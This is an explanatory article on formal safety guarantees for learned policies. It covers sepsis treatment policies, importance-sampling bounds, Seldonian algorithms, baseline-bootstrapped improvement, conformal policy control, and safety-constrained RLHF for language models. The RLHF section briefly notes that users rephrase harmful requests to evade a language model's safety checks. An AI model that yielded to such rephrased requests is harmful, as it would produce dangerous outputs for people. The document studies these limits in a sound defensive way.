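# Formal safety guarantees for learned decision policies, and what clinical and other safety requirements ask of them

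## What is a learned decision policy, and what can a safety guarantee say about it?

A learned decision policy is a rule, fitted to data, that uses the information available about a situation to choose an action, such as a drug dose, a ventilator setting or a steering command. Such rules usually come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions whose effects may appear only later. A formal safety guarantee for a learned policy is a mathematically proven limit on how often or how badly the policy does harm, provided that certain assumptions hold. The proof is usually sound, but it is difficult to know exactly what it proves and whether the assumptions hold in the hospital where someone wants to use the policy.

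Much of the medical work concerns sepsis. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) defines it as life-threatening acute organ dysfunction due to infection, and estimates about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. In sepsis the blood vessels widen and the circulation may hold too little fluid, so blood pressure falls and the organs receive too little blood. Besides treating the infection, doctors raise the pressure mainly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, though too much of either can injure the patient. Intravenous fluids refill the circulation. Vasopressors, drugs such as norepinephrine, counteract the widening of the vessels (*Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, a review).

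How much fluid and vasopressor to give, and when, is poorly settled. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) suggest at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours (about two litres for a 70 kg adult), then vasopressors if blood pressure stays low. The panel rated the evidence as low certainty for that volume and very low certainty for that order of treatment. For patients whose organs still get too little blood after the first 30 mL/kg, it suggests either a liberal or a restrictive fluid strategy. Researchers keep returning to the problem because a policy learned from thousands of past patients might do better than a rule this loose.

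### The Markov decision process

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process, which has four parts. A *state* s describes the situation at one moment, such as a patient's heart rate, blood pressure and laboratory values. An *action* a is what the decision-maker does next, such as setting the doses for the coming hours. *Transition probabilities* P(s′ | s, a) give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. A *reward* r is a number scoring each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For a sick person this is an approximation, since the record captures only part of the physiology.

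A *policy* π maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. When someone follows a policy through one patient's stay, the result is a *trajectory*: the full sequence of states, actions and rewards. The *return* is the total reward over the trajectory, usually with later rewards counted slightly less through a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The value of a policy, J(π), is the average of G over all the trajectories the policy could produce. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest J(π).

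With a single score, gains in one respect can offset losses in another. To prevent this, designers can total whatever they want to limit separately, as the *cost*. The constrained problem is then to maximise J(π) subject to E[C] ≤ d, where C is the total cost of a trajectory, E[C] is its average under the policy, and d is the limit. Suppose C counts the four-hour blocks in which a patient's blood pressure is dangerously low, and d is one block per stay. If 95 patients in 100 have no such block, while the other five have low pressure for all 18 blocks of a three-day stay, the policy averages 0.9 blocks per stay and satisfies the constraint. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) makes the general point that limits on expected cost may not suffice in the clinic when a rare violation is severe.

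### Why medicine learns from records

In the textbook setting, a program learns by trial and error. A chess program can lose a million games without harming anyone, but, as Steier (2025) observes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a clinical trial cannot keep assigning a harmful treatment for thousands of episodes while an algorithm converges. Researchers in medicine therefore mostly learn policies *offline*, from records of what clinicians did. The policy that produced the data, in this case the clinicians' habits of treatment, is called the *behaviour policy*.

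Patient records, however many there are, show only the outcome of the treatment each patient received, not the outcomes of the alternatives. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when an algorithm simply maximises estimated value. If clinicians seldom gave a treatment to comparable patients, its estimated value is an extrapolation, and some extrapolations will be too high. A search for the highest estimate tends to select these overestimates. The data's *support* is the set of situations and actions that appear often enough to learn from, and an unconstrained search tends to go outside this support.

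*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how a new policy would perform from trajectories that another policy produced. The aim is to reject a bad policy before it reaches a patient. Many methods give extra weight to recorded stays in which the clinicians happened to act as the new policy would have, which works only where the two policies overlap.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known learned policy for sepsis is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They trained it on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues report in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (2016) that it covers 38,597 adult patients and 53,423 adult intensive-care stays between 2001 and 2012,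 with an average of 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory measurements per hospital admission. Dates of death outside the hospital come from a US Social Security file, so researchers can tell who was alive months later. Researchers can get access after they complete a course on protecting human subjects and sign a data use agreement, and this openness helped make MIMIC-III the field's common test bed.

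From this database the developers took 17,083 admissions of adults with sepsis and up to 72 hours of data around the onset of each. They then built the policy in steps:

1. They cut each stay into four-hour blocks and described each block by 48 variables. A clustering algorithm sorted the blocks into 750 groups of similar patients, and these groups are the states. Two further states stand for death and discharge.
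2. They divided the doses of fluid and of vasopressor into five levels each: none, and four levels that split the non-zero doses into quarters. The combinations make 25 actions. The grid is coarse at the top, where every fluid volume above 530 mL in four hours counts as the same action.
3. They estimated the transition probabilities by counting how often each action in each state led to each next state, and discarded any transition that occurred fewer than five times.
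4. They set the reward to +100 at the end of the trajectory if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and −100 if not, with nothing in between.
5. They solved the model by policy iteration. The algorithm starts with a random policy, computes the value of every state under it, switches each state to the action with the best expected result, and repeats until no switch helps.

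Critics questioned two of these choices, the reward and the four-hour time step, and the developers defended both. In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) argued that treatment aimed at short-term numbers such as blood pressure or urine output can worsen long-term survival, so the reward should be the outcome that matters to patients. They conceded that four hours is coarse for a patient whose blood pressure can collapse in minutes, and called it an initial trade-off between the available data and the ability to model acute changes. The design has no separate cost, so apart from excluding rare transitions, it limits a particular harm, such as a long spell of low blood pressure, only to the extent that the harm shows up in deaths.

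Off-policy evaluation favoured the learned policy. In a second US database of 79,073 admissions, its median estimated value was 84.5 on the scale from −100 to +100, against 56.9 for the clinicians. The developers had to use survival to hospital discharge as the outcome there because 90-day survival was missing. Patients in that database received vasopressors 17% of the time, and under the AI Clinician they would have received them 30% of the time. These estimates come from records and have all the weaknesses of such data. The developers called the system a proof of concept and wrote that it was nowhere near ready to direct drug doses. A later UK study, listed by the Health Research Authority as *AI Clinician XP1*, set out to evaluate the system passively in working intensive-care units. In November 2026, Pei and colleagues still used MIMIC-III and a grid of 25 actions, but had a language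 model propose the doses.

### The four parts of a guarantee

Any guarantee about such a policy has four parts, and a reader must be able to identify all four to know what it guarantees.

1. **The property**: the quantity that the guarantee limits, such as an average cost or the chance of a particular event.
2. **The object**: the thing that has the property. It may be a dataset, a policy, a single action, or a whole system of software, staff and equipment.
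3. **The probability**: what varies when the guarantee speaks of "95%". It may be the data that happened to be collected, the patients still to come, or the random choices of the policy itself.
4. **The assumptions**: what has to be true for the proof to apply.

Take a plain sentence: "With 95% confidence, this policy causes no more low blood sugar than the current one." Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, designed an algorithm that supports sentences of this form, and tried it on simulated insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes. The policy sets the insulin dose before a meal, and one trajectory is one day. The user supplies a score for how much low blood sugar a day contained. Write g(π) for the average daily score under a policy π minus the average under the current policy, so that g(π) > 0 means more low blood sugar than before.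 If D is the data and a(D) the policy that the algorithm returns from them, the requirement on the algorithm is

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ,

and δ = 0.05 gives the 95%.

The property here is a comparison of averages, so if the current regimen already causes frequent low blood sugar, the new one may do the same and still pass. If the score only counts episodes, the new regimen can also pass by replacing many mild episodes with fewer severe ones. The constraint doesn't cover high blood sugar, which has to be included in the reward or given its own constraint. The "probably approximately correct" results that Steier surveys bound lost reward instead. They establish that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a learned policy comes within ε of the best achievable return. This bounds harm only to the extent that the designer included harm in the reward.

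The guarantee applies to the dosing policy as the algorithm returned it, not to any single injection or to the larger system of policy, pump and person. This distinction matters in a hospital because, as Zhao points out, clinicians may accept, modify, delay or ignore a recommendation, and the patient's treatment then results from a joint policy that nobody evaluated. Facts about a dataset are also easily mistaken for facts about a policy. For example, the AI Clinician's developers found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its suggestions. This finding describes the patients in the database and does not by itself bound the number of deaths that would follow if doctors adopted the policy.

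The 95% is the part of the guarantee most often misread. It describes how often the algorithm succeeds across random datasets D, not the share of days or patients that will be free of extra low blood sugar. If the data were collected afresh a thousand times and the algorithm run on each set, on average at most 50 runs would return a policy worse than the current one. Runs that keep the current policy because the data do not justify a change count as successes. If the algorithm kept the current policy in 900 of the thousand runs, as many as 50 of the 100 new policies could be harmful and the guarantee would still hold. So δ, the failure probability of the procedure, is different from the risk tolerance α, the largest rate or expected amount of harm that the user will accept from a policy in use. The two are easy to confuse because they often take similar values.

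Some of the assumptions are statistical. The recorded days must come from the same process as future days. Thomas and colleagues built their algorithms from tests such as Hoeffding's inequality, which requires a score with known limits, and Student's t-test, which requires averages that are roughly normally distributed. The data must also cover the actions the new policy would take. Steier notes that, without such coverage, consistent improvement is impossible unless one makes further assumptions. Developers should also test a policy on data they did not use to select it. The AI Clinician's developers built 500 candidate models and kept the one with the highest 95% lower bound on its value in held-out data. A bound that is right 95% of the time for one policy fixed in advance is right less often for a policy chosen this way from 500, because the selection favours lucky estimates. The natural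 remedy is to test the chosen policy on a fresh database.

The guarantee also depends on a non-statistical assumption, that the score captures the harm people care about. Thomas and colleagues state that their framework does not address undesirable behaviour that the user never considered. Across 200 simulated trials, their method never returned a policy that increased low blood sugar, and it could improve on the initial policy with three to six months of data. A conventional algorithm often returned policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. But these patients were simulated, and their physiology stays as the simulator defines it, which cannot be assumed of real patients.

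A constraint like g(π) ≤ 0 limits a number averaged over trajectories. A safety requirement starts from a hazard, a state of the whole system that can lead to harm, and sets a condition that the system must meet for the risk to be acceptable. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) used this approach for the AI Clinician, where one hazard was untreated low blood pressure. If the averaged number does not track the hazard, a policy can satisfy the constraint and still fail the requirement.

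## How can past records bound the harm of a policy nobody has tried?

Importance sampling uses records collected under one policy, the behaviour policy, to estimate the harm a new policy would do. A concentration inequality then turns the estimate into an upper limit on the harm, which holds with a chosen probability. The main difficulty is the amount of data these methods need.

### Reweighting the records

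Let π be the new policy and b the behaviour policy. The probability that π produces a particular trajectory is the chance of the starting state multiplied, at each step, by the chance that π picks the action and the chance that the patient then moves to the next state.

P_π(trajectory) = p(s₁) × π(a₁|s₁) × P(s₂|s₁,a₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × P(s₃|s₂,a₂) × …

Under the behaviour policy, b replaces π and everything else stays the same, because a patient's response depends on the dose and not on who or what chose it. If we divide the first product by the second, the starting probability and all the transition probabilities cancel. What remains is the importance weight:

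w = π(a₁|s₁)/b(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂)/b(a₂|s₂) × …

Now let C be the harm in a trajectory. Its average under π is the sum of P_π × C over all possible trajectories. Since P_π = w × P_b, that sum is also the average of w × C under the behaviour policy:

E_π[C] = E_b[wC].

An analyst can multiply each recorded patient's harm by that patient's importance weight and average the results to get an unbiased estimate of the average harm under a policy that nobody has used. This needs no model of the patient's physiology because the transition probabilities cancel.

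Suppose 1,000 similar patients each faced one decision, whether to start a vasopressor. Clinicians started it for 200 of them, and the new policy would start it 60% of the time. Each treated patient has a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each untreated patient has a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If 20 treated and 240 untreated patients were harmed, the recorded harm rate is 26%, but the weighted estimate for the new policy is (20 × 3 + 240 × 0.5)/1,000 = 18%.

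This works only if b gives a nonzero probability to every action that π might take. The analyst also needs the correct probabilities under b. A computer that randomises its own doses can log them, but for clinicians the analyst has to estimate them, and the weights will be wrong if doctors acted on something that the record omits. The new policy also must not depend on the trajectories that the analyst uses to evaluate it, a condition that Jiang and Li (2016) state explicitly in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*.

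### From an estimate to a bound

The 18% comes from one sample and could be too low by chance. Hoeffding's inequality limits that chance. Take n independent values that all lie in an interval of width R. The probability that their average falls short of the true average by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²/R²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

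true average ≤ sample average + R × √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

With 1,000 trajectories, δ = 0.05 and harm scored from 0 to 1, the margin is about 0.039. (Jiang and Li give the two-sided version, which has ln(2/δ) and a margin of 0.043, but for harm only the upper side matters.)

That margin applies when the trajectories come from the policy under evaluation. With importance weights, the values are w × C, and R grows to the largest possible weight. In the vasopressor example R is 3, so the margin is about 0.116 and the upper limit for the new policy is 29.6%. This limit is above the clinicians' 26%, so 1,000 patients are too few to certify any improvement with Hoeffding's inequality, even though the new policy's estimate is 18%.

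If the new policy always gives a treatment that clinicians gave to 2% of comparable patients, the weights reach 1/0.02 = 50 and the margin is about 1.9, which is useless for a score that cannot exceed 1. Getting back to 0.039 would take 2.5 million trajectories, because the margin shrinks only with the square root of n. With the 17,083 admissions behind the AI Clinician, the margin would still be about 0.47.

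Hoeffding's inequality is this pessimistic because it uses only the range of the values. The empirical Bernstein bound also uses their measured variance, and the range appears only in a term that shrinks as 1/n rather than 1/√n. If the weights reach 50 but the weighted scores have a standard deviation of 1, then with 10,000 trajectories the empirical Bernstein margin is about 0.07, compared with 0.61 for Hoeffding. Both bounds hold for any distribution within the range and at any sample size.

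Student's t-test and the bootstrap are approximate. The t-test adds a multiple of the standard error to the sample average, which is correct if that average follows a normal distribution. The bootstrap draws many new samples from the data, with replacement, and sets the limit from the spread of their averages. Neither uses the largest possible weight, so both give much tighter limits than bounds that do, but both can fail badly when a few large weights matter. Suppose the rare treatment above harms 2% of the patients who get it, and about 20 of the 1,000 recorded patients received it. In about 67% of such datasets, none of those patients is harmed, so every weighted score is zero and both methods wrongly put the 95% upper limit at zero. From the same data, the empirical Bernstein bound gives a limit of 0.43, which is valid but too far above the true rate of 0.02 to be of much use.

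Researchers mostly accept the approximation anyway. Jiang and Li write that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice. Thomas and colleagues measured how much extra data exactness requires on a simpler task, predicting job applicants' performance from their résumés without favouring one of two groups. Their algorithm based on Hoeffding's inequality needed about 500,000 past applicants to return an answer more than half the time. The version with a t-test needed about 1,500, and its error rate stayed below the permitted 5%. This is good evidence for the t-test on well-behaved data, like the data in that simulation, but not on records with extreme weights.

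### Why long treatments are harder

Importance weights multiply over time. If the new policy is 1.5 times as likely as the clinicians to take the recorded action at each of ten steps, the weight is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A three-day stay divided into four-hour blocks has 18 steps, so the same ratio gives a weight of nearly 1,500. Jiang and Li note that the variance of the estimate can easily grow exponentially with the number of steps.

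A deterministic policy, which picks a single action in each state, has a different form of the same problem, because a trajectory's weight drops to zero at the first step where the clinician did something else. If clinicians matched the policy half the time, independently at each step, only one 18-step stay in 262,144 would match throughout, so a database of 17,083 admissions would probably contain none.

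Several techniques partly address this problem. Harm in the second block of a stay cannot depend on doses in the tenth, so the analyst can weight each step's harm by only the ratios up to that step. This helps with harm that appears during the stay, such as low blood pressure, but not with a death at the end. Weighted importance sampling divides by the average weight, which makes the estimate much steadier but adds some bias. The analyst can also keep the new policy close to the old one, so that the ratios stay near 1.

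Doubly robust estimators bring in a predictive model. One could simply fit a model of how patients respond and compute the new policy's value from it. Such an estimate has low variance, but if the model is wrong the estimate is biased by an amount that is hard to determine from the data. The doubly robust method starts from the model's prediction and uses the weighted records only to correct it. Jiang and Li extended it from single decisions to sequences, working backwards from the last step:

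V_DR = V̂(s) + ρ × ( r + γV′_DR − Q̂(s,a) ).

Here V̂(s) is the model's prediction for the new policy from state s, and Q̂(s,a) is its prediction after action a. ρ is the importance ratio for this step, r is the recorded reward (or cost), and V′_DR is the same estimate computed from the next step onwards.

In the vasopressor example, suppose the model predicts harm in 12% of treated patients, when the records show 10%, and correctly predicts 30% for the untreated. The model alone would put the new policy's harm at 0.6 × 12% + 0.4 × 30% = 19.2%. The 200 treated patients, a fifth of the total, have a weight of 3 and an average error of −2 points, so the correction is 0.2 × 3 × (−2) = −1.2 points, which brings the estimate back to 18%. As long as the weights are right, a poor model adds noise but no bias. When the weights also have to be estimated, the estimate is still right, with enough data,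 if either the weights or the model is correct, which is why the method is called doubly robust.

Jiang and Li found their estimator much more accurate than plain importance sampling on benchmark problems. When they used it to decide whether to accept new policies, they accepted more of the good ones with the same protection against bad ones. A good model removes the noise from the random choice of actions but not from the patient's own course, and whether a particular patient survives is largely unpredictable even for a perfect model. A good model also does little to tighten an exact bound, since the range in Hoeffding's inequality still depends on the largest weight. Some of the difficulty is inherent in the problem. Jiang and Li derived a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimator and showed that theirs reaches it in certain cases.

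### The Seldonian framework

The combination of importance weights with a bound of this kind is known as high-confidence off-policy evaluation. It checks a policy that somebody has already chosen. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, the version of their work that *Science* published in 2019, made the check part of the learning algorithm. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* who makes predictions about society in terms of probabilities. A typical one runs as follows:

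1. The user chooses δ and defines g, in the simplest case by writing a harm score for a single trajectory. The user has to be able to recognise harm, but need not know which policies cause it.
2. The algorithm splits the data into two parts, D₁ and D₂.
3. Using only D₁, it searches for one candidate policy with a high estimated return and a good chance of passing the test to come. The form of the test and the size of D₂ are known in advance, so the search can allow for the margin.
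4. Using only D₂, it computes an upper bound U on the candidate's g that holds with probability at least 1 − δ.
5. If U ≤ 0, it returns the candidate. If not, it returns "No Solution Found".

The algorithm fails if it returns a policy with g > 0. It returns a policy only when the upper bound U ≤ 0, so in every failure U lies below the true value of g, which happens with probability at most δ. "No Solution Found" counts as safe, on the assumption that the existing policy then stays in place. Thomas and colleagues note that the framework may not suit applications that require a new decision, and that an algorithm that always answers "No Solution Found" meets the requirement trivially. A guarantee of this kind is therefore worth little unless we also know how often the algorithm returns a policy.

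The proof holds only if the candidate is fixed before anyone looks at D₂, which is why the data are split. If 100 slightly harmful policies each had an independent 5% chance of passing the test by luck, at least one would pass in 99.4% of datasets, and an algorithm that searches for a passing policy would find it. With a separate D₂, the policy chosen using D₁ has to pass again on data that had no influence on its selection, so its chance of passing by luck is again 5%.

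The Seldonian Toolkit's *Example*, an insulin-dosing tutorial for software that implements the framework, describes how a search can pick a result that looks good only by chance. The developers wanted to find the best range of dose settings within a wider range that a physician had proposed. When the algorithm could choose a range of any size, it shrank the range until only a few recorded days fell inside. Penalizing small ranges did not fully solve the problem, so the developers set the area of the range in advance.

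If there are only a few candidates, the algorithm can test all of them on the full data instead of splitting it, and divide δ among the tests. With 27 candidates and one extra bound for the current policy, each test runs at δ/28, and the Hoeffding margin for 1,000 unweighted trajectories rises from 0.039 to 0.056. That increase is small, but somebody must list the candidates beforehand.

The guarantee also covers only one run. Thomas and colleagues note that after k runs on growing data, the probability of having returned at least one harmful policy can be as high as kδ. If a hospital retrained its policy every month with δ = 0.05, that probability could reach 60% within a year, unless the hospital divided δ among the runs or used bounds designed for repeated looks at the data.

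### The diabetes experiment

The simulated adult in Thomas and colleagues' insulin experiment came from software that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials in the preclinical testing of treatments. A standard formula sets the dose before each meal:

dose = (blood glucose − target)/CF + carbohydrate in the meal/CR.

CR and CF are two personal settings, and a lower value of either means more insulin. In the experiment, a physician proposes a range for each, 8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF. The program draws a pair at random every day, because a single fixed pair would give no information about any other. The algorithm can choose one of 27 narrower ranges, each covering a quarter of the original area, or keep the original. The harm score measures how far blood glucose falls below 108 mg/dL, minute by minute, and gives disproportionate weight to large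 shortfalls.

This set-up avoids most of the trouble with importance weights. There is only one random draw a day, so the weights don't multiply over time. The probabilities are known exactly because the program made the draws. Every candidate range covers a quarter of the original, so a day's weight is either 4 or 0. After rescaling, the estimate for a candidate is essentially the average over the days whose settings fell inside its range, about one day in four. The algorithm ran 27 tests on the full data instead of splitting it, and used a t-test instead of an exact bound. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms with approximate bounds "quasi-Seldonian". To reduce the noise further, the algorithm also used predictions from a somewhat different simulated patient, much as a doubly robust estimator uses a model.

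The comparison algorithm used the same estimates but picked the range with the highest estimated return. Its reward penalised low blood sugar more heavily than high. Each algorithm ran 200 times, with δ = 0.05.

The standard algorithm always returned a new policy, and its frequent failures came mostly when it had little data. After roughly 75 days of data, it increased low blood sugar in about 5% of runs or fewer. The Seldonian algorithm never increased low blood sugar. It made its first changes with as little as one month of data, made them frequently from about 75 days, and always found an improvement by five months. (The 2017 preprint gave three to six months.) The guarantee therefore had little downside in this experiment, because the Seldonian algorithm began making frequent changes at about the time the standard one became reliable. The important difference was in the first two months,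 when the standard algorithm had too little data to choose policies reliably and its user had no way to tell.

No failures in 200 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%, which is below the permitted 5%. Without the second patient's predictions, the algorithm failed occasionally, but still in well under 5% of trials. Thomas and colleagues repeated the experiment on all ten adults in the simulator, with 32 trials each, and the failure rate again stayed below the limit.

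Because the constraint covered only low blood sugar, both algorithms increased the time the patient spent with high blood sugar. When Thomas and colleagues constrained high blood sugar instead, each of the 27 candidates either broke the constraint or had a lower return than the original. The Seldonian algorithm correctly returned "No Solution Found" in every trial.

The guarantee still means only that a new policy is no worse than the current regimen, which may itself be unsafe. Here the current regimen was an average over a range that included settings which cause frequent low blood sugar. Thomas and colleagues used the same starting range for all ten adults, although it suited some of them badly, and they state that the constraint may then require improvement only on a poor regimen. Their preprint describes an alternative in which the user sets an absolute limit on the probability of a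 bad outcome. This is closer to what people mean by safe, but if no candidate passes, the current regimen continues, and nobody has shown that it meets the limit.

Sepsis treatment lacks almost all the conditions that made this experiment easy. A stay involves many decisions instead of one draw a day, clinicians do not randomise their choices or log the probabilities, and some of the doses that a new policy might favour are rare in the records. The safety test is still valid, but with exact bounds it will most likely return "No Solution Found".

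### Language models trained from human feedback

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the framework to language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer, and further training steers the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. In the terms used so far, the language model is the policy, the prompt is the state and the whole response is a single action.

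An earlier method, Safe RLHF, already kept reward and cost separate. It trains a reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a cost model on judgements of harm, and then maximises the reward while keeping the average cost below a threshold τ. But it gives no guarantee that the finished model meets the threshold. Chittepu and colleagues added one in the Seldonian way:

- They split the prompts into a training set and a safety set.
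- During training they enforced a deliberately pessimistic constraint. The average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation has to stay below τ, and they inflated the multiple because a long search tends to overfit its own data.
- They then ran a t-test on the costs of the trained model's responses to the safety prompts. If the upper bound is too high, the method returns "No Solution Found".

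The safety test uses no importance weights. A language model can answer the safety prompts without anyone acting on the answers, so the test can evaluate the candidate's own answers. This removes the main obstacle to off-policy evaluation in medicine, but the harm score comes from a learned model instead of observed outcomes.

To check the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model 30 times, each time with δ = 0.1 and 1,000 training examples. None of the 30 models exceeded the cost limit on a large held-out set. The result agrees with the theory but tests it only weakly. Thirty successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 9.5%, just under the 10% that δ = 0.1 permits. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the experiment didn't show the test rejecting an unsafe model.

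In another experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model at five increasingly strict thresholds, with 4,000 prompts set aside for the safety test. Their method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. Each threshold was run only once, so the experiment doesn't show how often this difference would occur. The extra caution did not seem to make the model less useful. On 100 new prompts, a GPT-4-class model judged the new method's responses more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55 cases and less helpful in 30. It judged them more harmless in 46 cases and less harmless in 29.

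The guarantee limits the average score from the cost model, but that does not necessarily limit harm, because many innocuous responses can offset a few dangerous ones. The threshold is also hard to interpret, because the cost model learns only from comparisons. Adding the same constant to every score would leave all the comparisons unchanged, so the training does not determine which score means "harmless". Safe RLHF adds training terms that push harmful responses towards higher scores and harmless ones towards lower scores, but Chittepu and colleagues left these out. A threshold of zero therefore has no fixed meaning until somebody compares the scores with human judgements of actual responses.

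The proof also assumes that the prompts users send come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues say this can fail when users rephrase harmful requests to evade detection. Unlike patients' bodies, which do not adapt to defeat a dosing policy, some users of a language model will deliberately look for the prompts on which it does worst. A bound on the average over ordinary prompts does not cover those prompts.

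## How can a trusted policy limit what a new one does?

Bounds from past records are loose mainly because a new policy may choose treatments that clinicians seldom gave. One remedy is to start from a policy that people already trust, the *baseline*, and let the new policy depart from it only where the records support a change, or only by a limited amount. Researchers call the aim *safe policy improvement*: with high probability, the new policy is at most a stated margin ζ worse than the baseline. In symbols,

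Pr( J(π) ≥ J(π_b) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where J is the average return, π is the policy that the algorithm learns from the data, and π_b is the baseline. In medicine the baseline is usually the clinicians' behaviour policy.

### Copying the baseline where records are few

In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (SPIBB), Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) proposed an algorithm that counts how often each action occurs in each state in the data. If the count is below a threshold N, the new policy must copy the baseline policy's probability for that action. The algorithm can optimise the probabilities of the other actions.

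Suppose that in one state clinicians choose among three doses of a vasopressor with probabilities 0.88, 0.11 and 0.01, and that 1,000 records contain 880, 110 and 10 uses of them. The common dose harmed 88 patients (10%), the second dose harmed 33 (30%), and the rare dose harmed none. An ordinary algorithm that minimises estimated harm would give everyone the rare dose, on the evidence of ten patients. With a threshold of 50, SPIBB does the following:

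1. The rare dose has only 10 records, so it keeps its probability of 0.01.
2. The other two doses have enough records, and together they hold a probability of 0.99.
3. The better of those two, here the common dose, receives all 0.99, and the second dose drops to zero.

Estimated harm falls from 12.1% to 9.9%. When a treatment has many steps, "better" means a higher estimated value, which includes later consequences, and the algorithm repeats the procedure in every state until the policy stops changing.

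The rule restricts only rare actions. If the second dose had looked better, SPIBB would have raised its probability from 0.11 to 0.99 based on 110 records. The rule also prevents SPIBB from lowering the probability of a rare action, so if all ten patients on the rare dose had died, SPIBB would still give it to one patient in a hundred. Laroche and colleagues tested a variant in which the probability of a rare action can fall but not rise. They have no safety proof for it, but it was usually safer and better in their experiments.

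For the original rule they proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is at most ζ worse than the baseline, where

ζ = 4V/(1 − γ) × √( (2/N) × ln( 2 × |S| × |A| × 2^|S| / δ ) ) − estimated gain.

V is the largest possible magnitude of the return, γ is the discount factor, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The estimated gain is the new policy's advantage over the baseline in the model fitted to the data. A higher threshold shrinks the first term but leaves fewer actions free to change, which reduces the gain.

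Laroche and colleagues point out that importance sampling can need exponentially more data as treatments get longer, whereas the margin in their bound grows only in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), a common measure of how far ahead a policy plans. But their theorem requires a finite set of states that actually determine what happens next, and it assumes that the baseline produced the data.

The constants are also enormous. In a model the size of the AI Clinician's, with 752 states, 25 actions and returns between −100 and +100, the returns of two policies can differ by at most 200 points. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, the first term drops below 200 only when N exceeds about 43 million records for a single action in a single state. The AI Clinician's developers had 17,083 admissions in total, so the theorem guarantees nothing at any threshold a hospital could use.

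The rule may still be a good one. In one experiment, a program had to cross a five-by-five grid on which a quarter of its moves went astray. The baseline scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues drew a new dataset and trained new policies 100,000 times, then averaged the scores of the worst 1% of runs. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved on the baseline on average but did very badly in its worst runs, sometimes even with large datasets, because the baseline made some moves so seldom that the data held only one or two examples of them. With a threshold of 20, SPIBB stayed safe in its worst runs and came close to the best possible score on large datasets. The theorem cannot explain this success, because its first term is about 128 for that grid and threshold, while scores range only from 0 to 1.

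### Conformal risk control

A second approach sets a limit on harm directly and uses calibration data to find how far a system can go before reaching that limit. It builds on *conformal risk control*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2024.

Suppose a program raises an alarm when a patient's sepsis score passes a threshold, and a hospital will accept missing 10% of sepsis cases (α = 0.1). Lowering the threshold can only reduce the number of missed cases. The hospital takes 99 past sepsis patients as calibration data, assumes in advance that the program will miss the next patient too, and picks the highest threshold at which

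(missed calibration patients + 1) / 100 ≤ 0.1.

The program may therefore miss at most nine of the 99. The next patient's chance of going undetected is then at most 10%, averaged over the possible calibration sets and patients.

The proof has two steps. First, someone who already knew the outcomes of all 100 patients could set the threshold so that the program missed at most ten of them. If the patients are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new patient is equally likely to be any of the 100 and so has at most a 10% chance of being one of those missed. Second, the hospital's threshold is at least as cautious as this one, because the hospital counted the unknown patient as a miss. A more cautious threshold never misses more patients, so the 10% limit holds for the hospital too. The second step fails if more caution can increase the loss.

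### Capping the departure from a safe policy

An alarm threshold changes whether a given patient counts as missed. A dosing policy has no such dial, because no setting makes a particular dose less toxic. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, therefore put the dial on the policy. They start from a safe policy π₀ and a new policy π₁ that someone has optimised in any way at all, and define a compromise between them:

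π_β(a|x) is proportional to min( π₁(a|x), β × π₀(a|x) ).

The cap β limits the likelihood ratio, which is the new policy's probability for an action divided by the safe policy's. A very small β gives back the safe policy, and a very large one leaves the new policy unchanged. (Because the probabilities must be rescaled to add up to 1, the final ratio can exceed β.)

In the vasopressor example, the safe policy is the clinicians' habits. The new policy, trained for fast recovery, gives the three doses with probabilities 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. The 1,000 records are the calibration data. For each cap, the method weights each record by the probability of its dose under the compromise policy divided by the probability under the safe one. It then adds one imaginary harmed patient with the largest possible weight.

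| Cap β | Common dose | Second dose | Rare dose | Estimated harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
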